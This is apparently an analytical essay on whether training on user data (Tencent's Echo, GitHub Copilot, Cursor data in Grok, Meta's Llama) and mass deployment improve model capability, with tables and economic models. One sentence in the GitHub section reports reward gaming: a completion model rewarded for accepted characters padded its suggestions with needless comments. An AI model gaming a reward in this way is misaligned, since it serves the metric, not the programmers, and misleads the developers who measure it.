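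Suppose a programmer is writing a function that averages a list of prices. The code before the cursor opens the function, and the code after it returns the result. CodeBuddy suggests dividing the sum of the prices by the number of prices. The programmer accepts this, but adds a condition that returns zero if the list is empty, and then opens another file.

Echo uses the code before and after the cursor as markers. While both markers stay unchanged and the cursor remains between them, Echo treats the edit as unfinished. When the programmer moves to another file or changes a marker, it takes the code in the gap as the final version, which in this case is the calculation with the condition for an empty list.

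People often write far more in the gap than a tool could usefully suggest at once. A second language model therefore cuts the final code down to the next logical step, without changing how it works, and a checker removes samples with errors or passwords. Dong and colleagues then use SFT to train the model, which means minimising

−Σ log p(token | code before the gap, code after the gap, earlier tokens in the gap),

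where the sum runs over the tokens of the programmer's final code.

The programmer's correction thus becomes part of the training target. Whether it makes the model more capable depends on the correction. Checking for an empty list is good practice almost everywhere, but returning zero when the list is empty is a local convention. At another company, a program that treated "no prices" as "a price of zero" could send out wrong invoices. Training on this example teaches the model both the check and the convention.

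Dong and colleagues compared Echo with a version trained by SFT on static examples written by people. The acceptance rate is the share of suggested blocks that users adopted, and the generation rate is the share of code written in a session that came from the model.

| Users | Acceptance rate, static examples | Acceptance rate, Echo | Generation rate, static examples | Generation rate, Echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
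| Tencent Cloud staff | 25.7% | 35.7% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| External users | 25.0% | 37.6% | 36.1% | 40.6% |

The improvement among staff came over five months, while the model's main training set stayed at 50,000 samples and the researchers refined how they extracted, shortened, checked and mixed them. The rise is therefore better evidence that careful selection matters than that the model kept learning as users produced more data.

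The results for external users suggest that the model hadn't just learned one company's style. Acceptance rose in every programming language listed, by between about 10 percentage points (Java) and 17 (Python). But programmers everywhere share some habits. For example, they prefer suggestions they can check in a few seconds, which is why Dong and colleagues shortened the training examples.

In the table, acceptance among staff rose by 39% in relative terms, but the generation rate, the amount of model-generated code per line that people wrote themselves, rose by only about 14%. Echo must therefore have shown fewer suggestions, or users must have accepted shorter ones. If the generation rate counts all accepted code, the number and length of suggestions together must have fallen by roughly 18%. As with Tab, some of the higher acceptance rate probably came from suggesting less.

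Dong and colleagues chose not to emphasise standard programming benchmarks because they consider these a poor guide to everyday work. That is reasonable for a product team, but it leaves no independent measure of whether Echo solves harder problems. The study also lacks a comparison with static code shortened and filtered in the same way, so the gain could come from better-prepared examples as much as from users' corrections.

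### How much data did Echo need?

Tencent's evidence on data volume is narrower than its conclusions. Dong and colleagues trained versions for Python on 30,000 to 200,000 samples and report that performance improved with more data, apart from some outliers, without levelling off. They measured performance with BLEU, a score originally developed for translation that counts how many short word sequences match a reference answer.

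BLEU measures how closely a model's code matches a reference, without running the code. A correct solution can score badly because its variable names differ, and a wrong one can score almost perfectly if its only error is using "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". A higher BLEU score is therefore better evidence that the model's output resembles what programmers wrote than that the model has become more capable. Dong and colleagues didn't repeat the live test of acceptance with different amounts of data.

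Even the largest of these training sets is small compared with the number of completion requests employees make. The 10,000 employees made an average of 273 requests each per day, or at least 2.7 million in total. The largest set, with 200,000 samples, equals about 7% of one day's requests, and the 50,000 samples behind the main result equal less than 2%. Many requests are near-duplicates or unusable, so collecting that many good samples would take longer than these figures suggest.

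Dong and colleagues nevertheless describe user data as an "inexhaustible data engine" and predict that widely used products will have an advantage competitors can't easily match. Their experiment shows improvement up to 200,000 samples for one small model (6.7 billion parameters), on one language and by one measure, but doesn't test that prediction. They recognise that the final code is sometimes a quick workaround rather than a good solution, and that this will matter more as models improve. Copying a programmer's workaround would make a model worse if the model would otherwise have written something better.

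### GitHub's employees and its customers

GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes Copilot, also began by training on data from Microsoft employees' use of the tool. In *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy*, GitHub reports that it started doing this over the previous year and saw "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. It gives no figures, doesn't describe the model it compared against and doesn't explain how it separated the effect of this data from that of other changes.

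GitHub used this result to justify collecting more. Since 24 April 2026 it has trained on data from people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. The data can include the following:

- requests, and suggestions that the user accepted or changed
- the code around the cursor, comments and documentation
- file names, the structure of the project and how the user moves through it
- thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

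GitHub doesn't train on data from Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise, or on code repositories that belong to companies on its enterprise plans. It also doesn't train on code that is merely stored in private repositories, but if an individual uses Copilot in one, GitHub may train on the code that Copilot processes. It may share the data with Microsoft but not with outside AI companies.

GitHub reasons that if data from Microsoft's staff improved the models, data from a broader group of users would improve them for more kinds of work. This is plausible, since a student's first website or a hobbyist's game may look very different from Microsoft's code. But the published result covers only employees, and GitHub has not compared employees' data with the same amount from the public.

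GitHub has explained more clearly what it learned from staff when it built another feature. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes a model that predicts the next change a programmer will make nearby in a file. The team first trained it on pull requests, which are changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and did worse than an ordinary language model without this training.

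A pull request contains only the finished change, not the order of the edits, the attempts the programmer abandoned or the moments when the right choice was to leave the code alone. The team then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers. A model trained on these sessions was the first to beat the ordinary models, and a small amount of carefully chosen data worked better than a larger amount chosen less carefully.

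This is good evidence that records of people at work contain information that finished code lacks. GitHub collected its records from volunteers in its own organisation, and they mainly showed how people edit. For later versions, the team added reinforcement learning in which a large reasoning model, rather than users, judged the suggestions.

GitHub compared each of three updates with the version it replaced. The last column multiplies the first two changes to estimate the number of accepted suggestions for the same amount of work.

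| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

The acceptance rate rose most after the May and November updates, but users accepted no more suggestions than before. They accepted many more only after the April update, when the rate rose least. GitHub made the May version suggest code less often because users had complained about too many suggestions. It also notes that some people wanted more, so no single setting suits everyone.

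GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and later keep. Its next completion model raised the number of accepted and kept characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

GitHub attributes those gains to training on nearly 10 million code repositories, synthetic examples and reinforcement learning that rewarded quality, relevance and helpfulness. It doesn't mention rewarding the model when individual users accepted its suggestions, so a company can apparently raise its acceptance rate without using acceptances as the reward. Counting more text led an early version of the model to pad its suggestions with unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for this.

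### SpaceX buys Cursor

The largest reported use of coding data involves Grok, the model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In April 2026, SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, announced a partnership with Cursor that let it either buy the start-up for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the collaboration, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). In June, SpaceX decided to buy Cursor, which would become a wholly owned subsidiary when the deal closed in the third quarter, according to a regulatory filing reported by WTOP (2026).

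In the filing for its stock-market listing, SpaceX had told investors that Cursor's access to developers' data, including their coding requests and design decisions, could help improve models such as Grok, according to Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*. The price suggests that SpaceX expected the purchase to be valuable, but along with the data it bought a popular product, many professional customers and a team that had trained good coding models cheaply. Cursor had plenty of user data but too little computing power, which SpaceX could provide.

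SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it as more a tool for coding and office tasks than a consumer chatbot. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) confirms in a footnote that the model had "supplemental training using anonymized Cursor workflow data" to improve its coding and its ability to carry out tasks with tools.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering both existing software and developers' interactions with coding agents. Much of this data may therefore be the code people were working on, rather than their instructions or reactions. SpaceXAI's public summary of its training content puts the entire text training set for Grok 4.5 at more than 10 trillion tokens. Cursor's share could be substantial, but the published ranges are too broad to calculate it.

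The stage at which user data enters training also matters. Before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had finished, Musk wrote that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into supplementary training. For Composer, by contrast, Cursor used users' reactions to set the reward. Neither company has reported using kept edits or dissatisfied messages as a reward for Grok. As far as they have disclosed, Grok learned from records of how programmers and agents work and from practising on tasks with automatic checks.

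### Did Cursor's data improve Grok?

Grok improved greatly between versions 4.3 and 4.5, but SpaceXAI's coding results don't show by how much, because its model card compares Grok 4.5 with rival models and leaves out Grok 4.3. In a test of professional office work, Grok 4.3 was rated 1,085 and Grok 4.5 was rated 1,535. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means a judge would prefer Grok 4.5's work about 93% of the time. According to handyai in *Model Drop*, Grok 4.5 scored 54 on a broad index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, 16 points above the previous Grok.

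Several other things changed at the same time. The new model has about 1.5 trillion parameters. Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* puts the older model at 0.5 trillion. Cursor describes training on a broad mix of scientific tasks and research papers, and in new RL environments with problems that even leading models fail to solve. Teams of agents built these environments to engineers' specifications. Two of Cursor's most senior engineering leaders had also joined xAI in February, according to The American Bazaar. Any of these changes could account for a large part of the improvement.

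Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI released in August, is the same size as Grok 4.5, so comparing the two rules out model size as an explanation. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives scores for both at the same level of effort.

| Coding test | What it covers | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | Tasks typical of work in Cursor | 66.7% | 69.9% |
| APEX-SWE | Connecting systems and diagnosing failures | 53.6% | 56.4% |
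| FrontierCode v1.1 | Changes good enough for a project to accept | 56.6% | 61.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | 54.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-Marathon v1.1 | Tasks that take many hours | 29.4% | 31.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Difficult command-line work | 15.7% | 26.0% |

Grok 4.6 scored higher than Grok 4.5 on all six tests, which mostly check whether a solution works and so measure ability better than acceptance rates do. But both models were trained on Cursor data, so the table doesn't compare models trained with and without it. SpaceXAI developed Grok 4.6 from Grok 4.5 using more Cursor data, longer supplementary training, material written by models, high-quality engineering texts and an improved training method. It also had Grok 4.5 write new example solutions and added practice environments for particular kinds of engineering.

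Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* lists most of these changes and doesn't mention user data among them. The model also improved on work other than programming. Its rating for office tasks rose from 1,526 to 1,753, and its score on a test of legal work rose from 12.9% to 15.8%. Experience using tools in Cursor might help with such tasks, but general improvements in training would also explain these gains.

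Grok's gain on CursorBench, which uses Cursor's own software and typical tasks, was among the smallest on the six benchmarks. It might have been the largest if Cursor's data had mainly taught Grok the habits of Cursor's users. However, CursorBench is the least reliable of the six for testing this. Cursor disclosed that an old copy of its own code had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on the benchmark. Cursor promised to remove the code for future models, but Grok 4.6 started from Grok 4.5, so some of the advantage may have carried over. That could have raised both models' scores and hidden some of the difference between them.

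The next version, Grok 4.7, improved again, from 65.2% to 71.0% on DeepSWE. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a new, larger base model and a longer period of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. It doesn't separate the effects of the new base model, the longer reinforcement learning, and any Cursor data used in training.

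## Does progress in capability require mass deployment?

Cursor's data may have helped Grok, but SpaceXAI changed too much else at the same time for anyone to tell how much. The same problem affects a broader claim, that a company has to release its models to the general public in order to build more capable ones. People who make this claim can mean any of four things:

- Companies need public chats to improve reasoning and coding.
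- Companies need public chats to make a model useful to ordinary people.
- Real use becomes necessary as tasks grow longer and harder to check.
- Companies need the revenue from deployment to buy computing power.

Developers can learn from real use without mass deployment. Tencent, GitHub and DeepSeek have all learned from employees or selected partners. Evidence that a developer needs real users therefore doesn't show that it needs the general public.

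### Strong models built with few public chats

If reasoning and coding ability depended on public chats, a developer that made little use of them should have fallen behind. Anthropic is the closest to a test case. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, Anthropic was the only one that did not train on users' inputs by default. Yet its Claude models were already among the best in the world at programming before it changed that policy in the autumn.

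This shows that a company could reach the frontier in 2025 without training on consumer chats by default, but not that the chats would have been worthless. Anthropic still had chats from users who had opted in. Business customers could also tell the company what its models did badly, even though their text stayed out of training. Claude might have been better with more chats.

DeepSeek-R1, a second case, learned to reason mainly from problems with checkable answers, although some users' questions went into its preference data. DeepSeek's app found a mass audience only after the company released R1 in January 2025, reaching the top of Apple's US download chart within about a week. R1 was already capable when it attracted these users, so their reactions to it can't have contributed to that capability.

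Other companies' users may still have contributed indirectly, because DeepSeek's pre-training data included answers from OpenAI's models. R1 is good evidence that a developer doesn't need its own mass audience, but weaker evidence that the same progress would be possible if no developer had one.

Some recent models were strong before the public could use them. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and described only limited use by its own staff. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 mathematical manuscripts that also came from an unreleased model, though it warns that some of the results may contain errors.

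Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was also strong before any general release. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, tested an early version. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, about the longest METR's tests can measure.

But both companies had already deployed many earlier models. A model developed in private can inherit practice tasks, automatic graders and synthetic examples from predecessors that millions of people used. So these cases show that a developer can make a particular model strong without releasing it, but not how far a company could get if it had never released anything.

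User numbers also don't closely match capability rankings. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, far more than Claude, but Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's general ability index in late September 2026 with 58 points. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and another Claude model had tied for first with 53.

This comparison is crude because the companies also differ in computing power, research staff and release dates, and a single new model can reverse the order. In a count of users, someone who asks for one recipe a month also counts the same as a programmer who works with a model all day. Still, the ranking is evidence against the idea that the company with the most users will have the most capable model.

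### How much an extra user is worth

Economists have studied a general form of the argument for mass deployment. A product attracts customers, their data improve it, and the improved product attracts more customers. Hagiu and Wright (2020) modeled this loop mathematically in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, with two companies competing for the same customers over many periods.

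For a company that has already served customers in N periods, the value of its product to each customer is

value = s + f(N).

Here s is the product's value without customer data, and f(N) is the value the company has added by learning from its customers. Beyond some amount of data, f stops rising. The best case for the company with the most users is when a company can apply what it learns from one customer to all the others. The winner of one period then gains a growing advantage and wins every later period.

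The loop doesn't always protect the company that started first. In an invented example, customer data have raised the value of an established company's product from $10 a month to $14, and more data can't raise it further. An entrant's product is worth $12 a month from the start, and one month of customer data would raise that to $15.

At first, the established company's product is worth $14 to customers and the entrant's is worth $12. If both companies have the same costs and the established one sells at cost, the entrant has to lose $2 per customer to win them. From the next month on, the entrant's product is worth $15, so the company can earn $1 per customer each month. If the entrant values each month's profit at 90% of the previous month's, those future profits are worth $9 per customer today, which justifies the initial loss if someone will finance it.

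For an AI company, s includes everything the model gains from pre-training, paid experts and practice on checkable problems. Mass deployment is therefore necessary only if f is large compared with s. In the experiments with public conversations, users' contribution to reasoning and coding was small or hard to detect. A large f is more plausible for tone, personal preferences and unusual requests.

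How quickly a product learns from data also matters. In *Is knowledge power?*, a less technical account, Hagiu and Wright give the example of smart thermostats, which learn a household's preferred temperatures so quickly that an early lead in data offers little protection. They add that competitors can sometimes copy an improvement they can see, or buy similar data elsewhere. Both happen with language models. A rival can read a chatbot's answers and hire people to write prompts like those users send.

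A power law can illustrate diminishing returns. Suppose a model's error rate on everyday requests is proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of conversations in its training data. Ten times as many conversations would then reduce the error rate by about 21%, since 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79. The exponents and the starting error rate in the table are invented for illustration.

| Conversations used in training | Error rate with an exponent of −0.1 | Error rate with an exponent of −0.3 |
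|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 million | 15.9% | 10.0% |
| 100 million | 12.6% | 5.0% |
| 1 billion | 10.0% | 2.5% |

With the lower exponent, a company with 100 times as many conversations as its competitor gets a model that makes 37% fewer errors. The competitor could plausibly make up for that with a better base model or better practice tasks. With the higher exponent, the same lead in data cuts errors by 75%, which would be much harder to overcome. Whether scale matters therefore depends on the exponent, which AI companies could estimate from their own archives but have not made public.

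Hagiu and Wright point out that the usual argument about diminishing returns does not hold for some products, because the last small improvements are the most valuable. A driver-assistance system that is right 99% of the time may be too dangerous to use without supervision, while one that is right 99.99% of the time may be worth a great deal. The same could be true of an AI agent that pays a company's invoices.

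If errors fell as slowly as in the first column, adding more conversations couldn't realistically achieve this, because cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% would take 10^20 times as much data. A developer would have to find the remaining failures and build practice tasks for them. A large number of users could help find those failures, but the developer wouldn't need to train on everything the users wrote.

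Hagiu (2024) later discusses chatbots in his slides *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*. He credits chatbot developers with significant progress in collecting feedback, for instance by letting users edit an answer or choose between two. But he thinks open models and large public datasets make it harder to build an unassailable position, except in the rare cases where a company has unique customer data.

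He also describes customised business chatbots that improve as one company's employees use them, but whose improvements don't carry over to the general model. This learning makes the company less likely to switch to a competitor but doesn't improve the developer's next frontier model.

There is little evidence from real markets to test these theories. ICLE, a law and economics centre that is sceptical of treating data as a barrier to competition, notes that few empirical studies of such feedback loops exist. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a policy paper from the Mercatus Center, argues that developers can get enough training data from open and commercial sources. That argument is about training data in general. Although a developer can buy text, code and expert answers, it can't easily buy a record of how people react to its own newest model.

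### Learning what ordinary people want

The case for public chats is stronger when the aim is a model that ordinary people find useful. Jin and colleagues argue that annotators judge single requests out of context, and that the amount of annotated data depends on how much a company spends on labelling. The number of real conversations grows with use, and they show how people's goals change as they work.

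To compare the variety of requests, the researchers took 500 examples each from WildChat and two datasets of annotated feedback. They used a language model to represent each request as a list of numbers and measured how far apart the requests were on average. The user requests in WildChat were the most varied, with a score of 0.865, but one annotated dataset came close at 0.848. The other scored 0.751.

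Jin and colleagues also used a random sample of 5,000 WildChat users to estimate users' preferences. About 60% seemed to want expert-level answers, while 24% wanted answers that a beginner could easily understand. Half preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred short ones. A developer that tried to satisfy the average user would disappoint many others.

Knowing what users want is valuable, but a company can learn it and act on it without training on transcripts, for example by adding a setting for answer length. The company doesn't need a mass audience to learn it either. With a random sample of 5,000 people, the margin of error for a share of 50% is about 1.4 percentage points. A sample of 5 million would reduce that to 0.04 points, but the added precision would rarely change a decision. Getting a representative sample is harder, because early testers and employees may want different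 things from the public.

Having a large number of users matters more for small groups, such as speakers of a rare language or people with an uncommon disability. To adapt to one person, the model mainly needs that person's history.

DeepSeek-R1's improvement on chat tests suggests that a developer can make a model considerably better at conversation without users' ratings. But language models graded those tests, and their grades may differ from the ones the public would give.

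Meta's models allow a comparison within one company. In the 2024 model card for Llama 3, Meta said it had not used its users' data in pre-training or fine-tuning. A year later, Meta's card for Llama 4 listed people's interactions with Meta AI among the model's data sources, along with public posts from Instagram and Facebook. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes the Llama 4 passage.

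If chats were decisive, Llama 4 should have impressed the public more. Llama 3 had been widely regarded as one of the best open models of its time, but Llama 4 had a more difficult launch. Meta advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) notes that the score belonged to an "experimental chat" version, which was different from the one people downloaded.

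The comparison can't establish whether the chats made Llama 4 worse, because Meta had also changed the architecture, trained the model to handle images as well as text, and used a larger model as its teacher. Competitors had improved too, so the public was comparing Llama 4 with stronger models. Meta didn't say how many conversations it used or at which stage of training. Still, the comparison shows that access to a very large public, and permission to train on its conversations, don't guarantee a model that people prefer.

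Meta has continued to use such data. EU law now requires developers to summarise what they trained on. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, a newer model, Meta answers "Yes" to questions about training on user interactions with the model and on data from its other services. The company names Facebook and Instagram but doesn't say how much user data it used or what effect it had.

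AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades these summaries, gave Meta's a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The project had found 80 summaries by December 2026 and lists another 46 models that appear to need one. For now, the law makes it easier to learn whether a developer used chats than whether the chats helped.

### Tasks that take months to check

Programs can check answers to many of today's practice problems within seconds or minutes. Real use may become more important for decisions whose results take months to appear or depend on how other people respond.

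Silver and Sutton, both known for their work on reinforcement learning, make the most ambitious version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think AI is running out of human-made data that could still improve a strong model, and that a fixed method of generating synthetic data would help only briefly because the model would outgrow it. They expect future systems to learn mainly from experience, meaning data a system produces by acting and observing the results.

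They use AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, as an early example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated another 100 million, about a thousand for each human proof, using software that checks whether each proof is valid. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

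Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement. A rater usually judges advice before anyone has followed it. If the best plan looks odd to the rater, the model gets a low reward and learns to avoid such plans. Silver and Sutton want to use grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A system that recommends an exercise plan could learn from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a language tutor could learn from its pupils' exam results.

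Users still set the goal, and the system can adjust how it combines the measurements based on how satisfied they are. If a plan improves someone's fitness but leaves them exhausted, they can report this, and the system can give more weight to rest. Silver and Sutton suggest that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning from other measurements. A user can also supply a grounded reward directly, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good after baking it.

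This argument supports giving AI systems contact with the real world more than it supports running a popular chatbot. AlphaProof needed a proof checker, and a system that designs new materials might need a laboratory. A fitness assistant would need many people who wear sensors, but a developer could recruit them for a study. The argument is mainly a forecast. Most of the successes that Silver and Sutton cite come from games, mathematics and other areas where a computer can easily measure the result. Their method is still unproven where results are slow to appear or disputed.

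Even a large archive of old records can't always replace data from real use. Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a start-up unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI, which built an AI assistant that arranged meetings by email. When asked whether Google's huge collection of emails and calendars threatened his business, its founder, Dennis Mortensen, replied that Google had no relevant data because its archive contained no negotiations between a person and an AI agent. The agent had to email people before anyone could learn how they would respond to it.

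The same problem will arise whenever agents do something new. A record of how shopkeepers negotiated with human suppliers won't show how they would treat an AI that sent them 50 offers in a minute. But x.ai was a small company, so its example supports deploying early to some real users rather than releasing to everyone.

The number of users matters when results are both slow and affected by chance. Suppose a developer has two versions of an agent that manages a small shop's stock. In a season, 50% of shops make a profit with the old version and 52% with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the developer would need about 9,800 shops for each version. With only 100 shops, it would have to repeat the test for many years, and both versions would be obsolete by then.

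A developer's own staff couldn't run almost 20,000 shops, but a few large business customers might provide that many. Those customers could also share their financial accounts, which would be much more informative than a shopkeeper's thumbs-up. The example is evidence for deployment on a considerable scale, but not for choosing a free chatbot over contracts with companies that do the relevant work.

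Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now leads Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which announced that it would go straight to superintelligence without releasing products first. His view has since become less strict. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed how SSI's model would learn from deployment. The Marketing AI Institute quotes him as adding that even the direct route would include a gradual release. His shift is notable because SSI has no chatbot business to defend, but a gradual release can begin with very few users.

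### Iterative deployment and the search for failures

OpenAI has long defended releasing a series of increasingly capable models, which it calls iterative deployment, mostly on safety grounds. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company explains that it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. It was therefore very cautious with GPT-2, an early language model, and withheld it at first for fear of misuse. It now expects gradual progress, in which people can learn from each system how to make the next one safe and beneficial.

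OpenAI gives three main reasons for iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models as it develops them: it learns about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people benefit from the technology. It also says it wants to observe real use to learn how to make reasoning models useful. But it doesn't claim that a model has to reach the mass market to become better at mathematics or programming. People who cite iterative deployment as evidence for that claim are going beyond OpenAI's argument.

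OpenAI's early experience supports the safety argument. In June 2020, it began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3 through its API. OpenAI reported in a later post that this had taught it far more about language model safety and misuse than research alone could have. Misuse often differed from what it had feared most. OpenAI learned this before ChatGPT existed, from customers it had admitted to a limited service.

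More recently, a small group of OpenAI staff found failures in a long-running model that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI allows for the possibility that a future model will be too risky for general release. It may then offer the model only to trusted users or in restricted environments, or keep it private and release only the tools or technologies the model has developed.

A small group will still miss rare failures. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations will appear about ten times a day in a service with 10 million daily conversations, but only about once every 100 days in a trial with 10,000.

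A failure helps improve the model only if someone notices it and can find a remedy. A programmer who sees that an agent has deleted the wrong file can report exactly what happened, but a casual user who gets a wrong answer about tax may never find out. For improving technical ability, a hundred reports from experts could easily be worth more than a million conversations in which nobody noticed the mistake. The wider public is harder to replace for finding failures that involve harmful advice, unusual languages or people in distress.

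### Revenue and computing power

Deployment can also make models more capable without any use of the conversations, because customers pay for access and the company spends the money on chips and researchers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, identify computing power, data and talent as important inputs to large AI models, and revenue can buy all three. With more chips, a developer can train a larger base model or let a model make more attempts at practice problems. If the resulting model attracts more customers, the company can repeat the process on a larger scale.

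This argument doesn't depend on users' ability to judge answers. A company could delete every conversation immediately and still benefit from the subscriptions. The argument also fits Claude's history better, since Anthropic earned money from customers while leaving most of their conversations out of training.

AI companies often get revenue and training data from different users. Business customers pay for the service, but the companies usually don't train on their data. Free users supply conversations for training but cost money to serve.

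In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 100 million free users, who each cost the company 20 cents a month, and 5 million subscribers, who each pay $20 a month and cost $8. The subscribers bring in $60 million a month more than they cost. Serving the free users costs $20 million, which leaves $40 million available for research.

Closing the free service would at first increase that sum to $60 million. But many subscribers probably began as free users, and advertisers might pay to reach the rest. Investors may also see a large audience as a sign of future profits and offer capital on better terms. A free chatbot can therefore be financially worthwhile even if it contributes nothing to training. It can also slow research, because chips that answer users' questions can't be used for training at the same time.

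Mass deployment is only one way to pay for computing power. Google and Meta can use advertising profits, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. SSI has relied on investors, and Cursor turned to SpaceX for chips. A developer could also sell only to businesses, since each contract might bring in as much money as many individual subscriptions.

The amount of money a developer needs depends on its aim. An established electronics company such as Xiaomi can afford a few million dollars for reinforcement learning without a successful chatbot. A company that wants to lead the field also has to pay for pre-training, failed experiments and salaries, and to pay again for each generation of models. Investors or a parent company may cover the cost for several years. If they expect the AI business to pay for itself eventually, the developer will need customers, though these need not be members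 of the general public.
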